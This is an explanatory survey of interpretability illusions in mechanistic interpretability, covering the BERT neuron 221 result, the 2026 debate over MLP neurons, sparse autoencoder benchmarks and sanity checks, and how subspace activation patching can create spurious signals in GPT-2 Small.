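# Interpretability illusions and the reliability of evidence in mechanistic interpretability

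## Reading a neuron's meaning from the texts that excite it most

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes at the intermediate steps are its activations. Engineers choose the network's layout, but training sets its numerical weights, so nobody writes down what each part is for. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, described the programme as breaking the network into components, working out what each one does and how they interact, and reasoning from there about the whole network.

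The most obvious component is the neuron, a single coordinate in a layer's list of activations. A direction is a weighted combination of activation values, and a neuron is the special case in which only one coordinate has a nonzero weight. In the ideal case described by Anthropic (2022), each neuron would respond to one recognisable feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons come close, but others are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, almost at right angles to the others. Each neuron then contributes to the directions of several concepts.

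To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often run a large collection of texts through the network and read the few that activate the neuron most strongly. If those texts share a theme, the researchers take it to be the neuron's meaning. This method takes little effort and the results often look convincing, but it can produce an interpretability illusion, which is an explanation that looks well supported but does not describe what the network computes.

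### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*) found the problem while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They fed BERT questions from the website Quora and looked at neuron 221 in its last layer. The questions that excited it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to encode song titles, or perhaps the grammar of such questions.

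Then they ran the same model on sentences from Wikipedia. The sentences that excited the neuron most opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940 or Everton football club entering talks about a stadium in June 2006. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters pulling things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of the three collections would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have nothing in common.

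To see whether neuron 221 was a fluke, Bolukbasi and colleagues assembled 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of English Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT places a marker token at the start of each sentence. As the sentence's embedding, they used the 768 numbers that the last layer computes at that marker. The score of a sentence with embedding *x* along a direction *v* is the dot product ⟨*x*, *v*⟩. For a neuron, *v* has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, so the score is the coordinate of *x* in that place.

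Annotators then saw sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some the top ten for a random direction, and some ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, looking for anything the sentences shared in topic, wording or structure. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether the set was drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
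|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The gap between the top rows and the bottom one shows that top-activating sentences resemble each other more than random ones do, so the annotators were not just imagining the patterns. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

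The result for random directions is more damaging. There is no reason to think a random direction is a unit of BERT's computation, yet the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons. If a readable pattern turns up 80% of the time for neurons and 82% of the time for random directions, finding one is almost no evidence that a neuron is a natural unit, though neurons may still be meaningful.

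### Why random directions look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. The first is that common datasets are narrow. In a map of the embeddings, the four corpora formed separate clusters, and a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. Each corpus therefore occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, and the sentences furthest along a direction in one region need not resemble those furthest along it in another. This holds even where the activations are of similar size. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases.

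That explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why there are patterns at all. For this they point to local clustering. BERT places similar sentences close together, so whichever way a direction points, the sentences at its far end are likely to come from a few tight clumps. A reader sees the clump and credits the direction. They distinguish three ways for a model to hold a concept:

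- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common wherever in the space one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A local concept is a cluster with no direction at all.

Their test for local clustering compares the similarities between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the whole embedding space with the similarities among the top ten sentences themselves. If the annotators' patterns come from clumps, the histograms of these two sets of similarities should overlap more for directions that the annotators found meaningful. They did, with an average overlap score of 0.026 for meaningful directions and 0.010 for meaningless ones (p = 0.0004). The evidence is weaker within individual corpora, where the difference is significant at the 5% level for the Quora questions and the novels but not for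 either Wikipedia collection.

The 1% of Quora sentences that lie furthest from the rest also filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 different neurons. These outliers don't account for the whole illusion, which persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% of sentences and when they left out the most distant 10%.

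Annotators are the remaining source. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. Some of those patterns probably come more from the annotator than from the sentences.

The same paper contains evidence that some directions do keep their meaning across corpora. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens (words or punctuation marks) appeared in each group. If a token's frequency rises or falls steadily through all five groups, the neuron's direction is related to that token in some way. In a single corpus, this would happen by chance for about 1.7% of neuron–token pairs, but it happened for 23% to 30%. It happened in all four corpora at once for 1.9% of pairs.

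That last figure is above chance, because the 1.7% chance rate applies to only one corpus. If the corpora were independent, a steady trend in all four would occur by chance in about one in 13 million pairs. So BERT does seem to have some global directions, but they track much simpler things than a neuron for songs would. The tokens with the most steady trends include "can", "is", "she" and "god". Top sentences are also a poor way to find such directions, because a sentence usually involves several concepts. A direction that mixes ten concepts might have one top sentence for each, with no visible theme.

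### What the BERT result does not cover

The annotated sample was small, at five to eight neuron sets per corpus. Results were weaker for the novels than for the other corpora, with both annotators finding a pattern in only three of six sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at earlier layers only informally. They also studied one embedding per sentence, whereas most later work follows a network token by token.

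A larger limit is that the "neurons" involved, the coordinates of BERT's final sentence embedding, are not what most researchers now mean by the word. Modern language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Part of each layer is a small network called an MLP, and "neuron" now usually refers to one of its hidden units. Each hidden unit passes its own value through a nonlinear function, which is a reason to expect the network to use it as a separate unit. The coordinates of BERT's sentence embedding come instead from the final layer's output, at the end of the residual stream.

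Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects typical transformers to use superposition (representing more concepts than there are dimensions) in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, Bolukbasi and colleagues were looking for coordinates with clean meanings in one of the places least likely to have them.

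However, neurons have also done badly elsewhere. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret.

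### The 2026 case for neurons

In 2026 several researchers argued that MLP neurons are mostly understandable after all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the learned dictionaries that many researchers had been using instead. In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He compares this with projects from 2023, one of which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

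The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as offshoots that a neuron grows during training. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible, and a researcher can check it by tracking the neuron during training. But a judge who may count neighbouring meanings as offshoots will find few neurons with unrelated jobs, and the 2021 annotators differed almost threefold in how readily they saw patterns. A figure of 90% would be strong evidence if the same audit found a much lower figure for random directions. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against relying too heavily on the number, since it changes with the threshold for weak activations.

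Cammarata's colleagues have put neuron descriptions to harder tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. They began with ablation, which means overwriting activations to remove the information in them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss, its prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model had to use the description to make predictions:

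- It could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Its simulation of the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
- It could write new text that excited the neuron more than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test alone would not have caught the 2021 problem. "Questions about the meaning of songs" would very likely have separated the Quora questions that most excited neuron 221 from random Quora questions, because the description was accurate within that corpus. Writing new text is a better test, since the text doesn't have to come from the corpus that suggested the description. It shows that the described texts are enough to excite the neuron, though not that nothing else does. The ablation result is the most useful of the three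 kinds of evidence, because it depends on how the rest of the network uses a neuron's activation, and a theme that only a reader can see has no effect on the loss. Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines, the comparison that most undermined the 2021 patterns.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) respond more directly to the 2021 result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November. They list the finding that explanations change with the dataset among the reasons the field moved away from neurons, and they answer it by examining both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Those weights are the same whether the input is a Quora question or a novel, so an interpretation of them cannot change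 with the dataset as neuron 221's top sentences did.

In one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The texts that excite this neuron seem unrelated, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John, but its output has one simple effect. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

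This does answer the 2021 objection, but only for a narrower question than "what does this neuron mean?" A neuron could contribute one concept in legal documents and another in recipes and still pass, because the test only covers concepts contributed "at once". The 1% also describes a sample of cases, so, as before, it may depend on which texts were sampled.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts that question to Goodfire. The pseudonymous author wants to know which prompts and documents the results rest on, and suggests trying gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself. These are sensible choices, because safety researchers most want explanations to hold on unusual inputs, and a description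 drawn from ordinary web text has had no test there.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply from another pseudonymous author, reports a problem inside the network similar to that of narrow datasets. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective only when measured on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. Unlike a researcher's choice of Quora, the router is part of the model, so the limited range of tokens is a fact about how the neuron operates, even though much of the selectivity is due to the router. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and the result may differ there.

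The same post tests sparsity across 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need more neurons on each token, though these make up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if nearly all of those neurons have short, accurate descriptions, nobody can explain a model's next word by reading 286,000 descriptions.

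On balance, the 2026 work makes a better case for neurons than any list of top texts could, mainly because of the ablations and the fixed output weights. The reported shares of neurons with "one job" are weaker evidence because they still depend on someone's judgement of which texts belong together.

### Cherry-picking

Hand-picked examples have misled people on both sides of this argument. Much of the field came to believe that networks scatter concepts across unrelated neurons largely because of one circuit in an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit in 2019, now says that the researchers misread it, and that it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw.

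Selection can inflate a claim at two points. One is the choice of inputs. Top examples show a neuron at its most extreme, and its weaker activations may look quite different. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines, and the estimate of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97% in small samples that count only strong activations. The other is the choice of neurons. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had printed only their most readable sets from a single corpus, the paper would have looked like a success for the method. (Researchers who study circuits can do the same thing by choosing easy tasks.)

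Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, the strongest activations are the most worth explaining, which is a fair defence of looking at the top examples. But the finding is about one model, and a researcher would need to check it in others. Even the top 3% of activations is a far larger and more varied set than ten sentences.

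Choosing neurons by their top texts does little harm if a separate test follows. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons partly from their top-activating passages and then tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is decent evidence that useful neurons exist and that people can find them. It can't be used to estimate how common such neurons are, because Shone and Dunlap did not choose them at random.

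For claims about neurons in general, the remedies are simple and mostly take little work. Researchers can draw the neurons at random and report all of them, including the ones that make no sense. They can show examples from the whole range of activation, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did when they counted words in five groups. They can mix random directions in with the neurons without telling the annotators, or the automated labeller (a common tool for naming the latents of sparse autoencoders), which are which. They can also write the description from one corpus and test it on another, which for neuron 221 would probably have taken only a few hundred sentences from Wikipedia.

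## Sparse autoencoders and what their scores show

For several years, many researchers looked for better units than neurons by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input. If superposition has packed many concepts into a few thousand neurons, an SAE might separate them.

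### How an SAE works

Let *x* be a language model's activations at one token, for example the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. The SAE's encoder turns *x* into a list *h* of latent strengths, and its decoder turns *h* into a reconstruction *x̂*:

*h* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which lets most latents stay off at any given token. Each column of the matrix *D* is one latent's direction, so *x̂* is a weighted sum of the active directions plus a constant. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

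‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the summed strengths of the latents, weighted by λ. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents at each token, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time.

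This loss does not measure meaning or how the network uses its activations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an SAE with an unlimited dictionary, which could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it. Researchers don't know the language model's true features, so they can't compare the dictionary with them and rely on proxy scores instead.

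### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench combines eight kinds of score, which Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs:

- **Loss recovered** is the share of the model's predictive ability that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.
- **Automated interpretability** is the accuracy with which a language model can predict, from a written description of a latent, which texts activate it.
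- **Sparse probing** is the accuracy of a simple classifier that detects a labelled concept, such as a review's sentiment, from one or a few latents.
- **RAVEL** measures whether editing latents can change one fact (the country Paris is in) without changing related ones (the language people speak there).
- **Feature absorption** measures how often a general latent stays off because a more specific latent has taken over some of its cases.
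- **Unlearning** measures whether suppressing certain latents removes dangerous biological knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** measures whether deleting a few latents stops a biased classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** measures whether deleting the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and no others.

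Some of these scores are less impressive than they seem. In SAEBench's version of automated interpretability, the judge sees four texts that activate the latent and ten random ones, so a judge that answered "no" for every text would be right about 71% of the time.

The benchmark's main result was that SAEs with good reconstruction at a given sparsity do not reliably do well on the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly less well than some rivals but did best on five other scores. That is a good reason to use several scores, but it doesn't show that any of them detects what a network has learned.

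### Networks with random weights

One way to find out is to use a null model, a system known to lack the structure that researchers are looking for. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three that had learned little or nothing:

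- the model as it was before training began
- a copy with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a similar copy that kept the trained token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input

A separate control used the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 sampled latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, consistent with the clear gap Anthropic found in 2023 for single-layer transformers.

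A likely reason is that a random network is still a fixed function. The word "papers" always has the same embedding and goes through the same arithmetic, so its activations are similar wherever it appears. An SAE can find that cluster, and "the word 'papers'" then accurately describes the latent. The noise control removes this regularity, which would explain its low score. In toy models, Heap and colleagues found some support for this idea and for the possibility that random networks add sparse structure of their own, but they did not settle which matters more.

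The researchers did find a difference, though, in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers handle more abstract concepts, but not in the random models. In layer 20 of one random network, for example, a latent fired on "Stark" in Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

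A wide spread means little by itself, since the noise control had one too, but only the trained models had latents with both a wide spread and a high interpretability score. The result is therefore a reason to doubt average interpretability scores as evidence of learned computation, but a much weaker reason to doubt SAEs. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

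### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. Then they trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs reached about 71% explained variance, the share of the variation in the data that the reconstruction captures. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK had a close match for just 3 of the 3,200. (A close match here means a cosine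 similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle.)

TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered, at least in the simpler version, so the other designs reconstructed the data fairly well while missing nearly all the features they were supposed to find. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because twenty features in 100 dimensions is about three times as dense a mixture as the 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues mostly use for Gemma. However, TopK again matched the true directions best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

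The second test used real activations from Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that trigger the latents stay random, while their thresholds and directions can change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

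The best handicapped SAE on each test scored close to the fully trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing (where guessing would score 0.50), and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. No single handicapped SAE matched the trained one on every test. The table shows the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
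|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training usually helps, though "nearly matched" is fair for some scores.

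A soft-frozen SAE can still learn quite a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but a latent that points partly along it could still be useful.

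Tighter limits partly answer this. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which limits the component in a new direction to about 0.31, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Both decoder baselines also let the encoder learn. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter comparison for those two scores, and the trained SAE looks better against it. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

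So the scores do reflect something the encoder learns. Researchers usually treat the decoder's directions as the network's features, but the scores are poor evidence about those directions because largely random ones can score almost as well.

### An audit of the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined six of the evaluations in SAEBench, which Chanin helped create. To check whether scores improve as an SAE trains, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell over training, which would mean that an SAE gets worse as it learns. At SCR's standard setting of ten latents, its score also fell for two of the four SAEs.

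Tests on synthetic data gave similar results. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR. At the standard setting, TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing did much better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features that the SAEs could be expected to learn.

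Researchers usually need to compare SAEs that differ only slightly, so Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each with different random seeds. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the noise. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the other three are RAVEL's overall score and two settings of sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. On many of the remaining metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

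Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the quality scores. Its results varied by about 0.2% when Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE, compared with 23% for TPP with 50 deleted latents, but it did not reliably distinguish variants of one design. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. This weakens the earlier case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five scores on which those SAEs had done best.

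A score can be steady and still measure the wrong thing. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in the audit, yet SAEs that explained 71% of the variance had missed more than 90% of the synthetic features. RAVEL also separated similar SAEs, but the soft-frozen SAE did as well on it as the trained one.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Even an SAE-like model with excellent scores could work differently from the network it is supposed to explain. Chris Olah of Anthropic built a small example with transcoders in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), an informal note in which he claims only low confidence. Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they read a layer's input and predict its output, so they stand in for the layer's computation. An ordinary SAE only describes activations, and Olah thinks less can go wrong with it.

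The network in the example outputs the absolute value of each input number:

*y*ᵢ = |*x*ᵢ| = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

The original model handles each coordinate separately. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns this rule, using one latent for the positive half of each coordinate and one for the negative half. Olah then made a single point, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The faithful solution needs three active latents to handle *p*, but a latent that recognises *p* and outputs *p* can do it alone, so the sparsity penalty favours that latent. The transcoder learned such a latent, and the three ordinary ones shifted so that they no longer fired on *p*.

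The transcoder still gives the right output for *p*, and more sparsely than before. But if the second coordinate drops from 1 to 0.9, only the second output changes in the original network. In the transcoder, the special latent weakens, which lowers the first and third outputs too. Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised *p*.

Olah mostly fixed the problem in this example by adding another penalty, for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian (how much each output responds to a small change in each input) and the real layer's. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition probably blurs their Jacobians.

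Sparsity can distort ordinary SAEs in a related way, called feature absorption, which SAEBench measures. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for "pig" and another for "mammal" would need to activate both on a text about pigs. It can activate just one if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. A description based on the texts that activate the latent most strongly would probably not mention the exceptions.

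### Comparisons with simpler tools

SAEs could be useful without finding a network's true features, but in early comparisons they did worse than simpler methods. As Chanin recounts, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that probes built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression, even with scarce or noisy data, and Google DeepMind reported similar problems on a safety-related task in March 2025, when it also said it was giving SAE research lower priority. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared ways of steering a model, which means pushing its output towards a chosen concept, and found that simple prompting worked much better than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that AxBench used poorly labelled latents. They chose latents whose activity matched the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several of the forums,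 SAEs then came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still scored below prompting. Some of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels and the LoRA figure is for AxBench's original concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen see steering as a way to check labels, too. If strengthening a latent makes the model write about baseball, the evidence for the label "baseball" doesn't come only from the texts in one dataset, which was the problem with BERT's neuron 221. Anthropic used steering this way in 2024. When its researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum, the model's advice for getting to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

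Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with open SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract latents and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context, and latents with similar themes were hard to distinguish. Their model and SAEs differed from Anthropic's, so the results don't show that Anthropic's examples were wrong, but they do make those examples weaker evidence about latents in general. A researcher who can adjust the layer, strength and prompt until the output fits a label has many chances to succeed. Jørgensen and Hansen reduced this risk by choosing each latent's strength on one set of responses and scoring it on another.

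## Interventions on activations and the dispute over subspace patching

The texts that excite a neuron and most scores for SAEs show what activations correlate with. But a network can carry information that it doesn't use. A direction might separate questions from statements perfectly, yet have no effect on the model's answer because no later weights depend on it. To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and see how the output changes.

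The most common way to do this is activation patching, which takes three steps:

1. Run the model on one text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (text A), and save the activations of one component.
2. Run the model on another text, such as "The Colosseum is in" (text B), but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
3. See whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. But a whole component can hold many concepts at once, so researchers also use subspace patching, which changes the activation along only one direction, or a few. For a direction given by a unit vector *v*, the formula is

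patched = act_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the dot products of *v* with the activations on A and B. The result has A's value along *v* and B's values along every direction at right angles to it.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a hypothesis about the model, for instance that it records which of two names came first. The researcher works out how the answer should change if that record changed. Gradient descent then adjusts *v*, with the model's weights fixed, so that patching along *v* produces those answers as reliably as possible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes this as a "what-then-where" method because the researcher chooses an algorithm first and then looks for it in the activations. Researchers usually score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer.

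### How a patch can create a signal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this kind of test without carrying the signal in normal operation. Such a direction is the sum of two others:

- A disconnected direction varies with the input, but nothing later in the network depends on it.
- A dormant direction could change the output, but its value is nearly the same on all normal inputs.

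Patching along the disconnected or the dormant direction alone does not change the output. When *v* is their sum, *p*_A and *p*_B differ because of the disconnected part, and the patch adds that difference along all of *v*, including the dormant part.

Their toy network multiplies an input *x* by *w*₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, then takes the dot product with *w*₂ = (0, 2, 1) to get the output. The hidden values are always (*x*, 0, *x*), so the output is 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*. The third hidden value carries *x* to the output. The first also equals *x* but has an output weight of zero, and the second has an output weight of 2 but is always zero.

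The network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) on *x* = 1 and (5, 0, 5) on *x*′ = 5. Their dot products with *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so patching from *x*′ into *x* along *v* adds (4/√2)*v* = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. Patching the third value instead gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is also 5. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell the two patches apart, although neither of the first two hidden values carried the signal.

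### Name positions in GPT-2 Small

To look for the same thing in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. It consists mainly of attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal mostly concerns position, and amounts to "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name". "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. (How well this circuit accounts for the model's performance is a separate dispute.)

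Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in two places between these groups of heads: the hidden units of layer 8's MLP, which has no significant role in the proposed circuit, and the residual stream just after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. They mainly measured the percentage fall in the logit difference, which is the log-odds the model gives the right name over the wrong one. At 0% the patch has no effect on average, at 100% it reduces the difference to zero, and above 100% it makes the wrong name more likely than the right one.

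To find the connected part of the MLP direction *v*, they used the matrix that maps the layer's 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers for the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on those numbers, so removing *v*'s component in those dimensions leaves only the part that can affect the output.

| Patched activations | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
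|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part alone | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but replacing them along just one direction removed almost half of its preference for that name. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, which is consistent with the toy network. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect under the same test.

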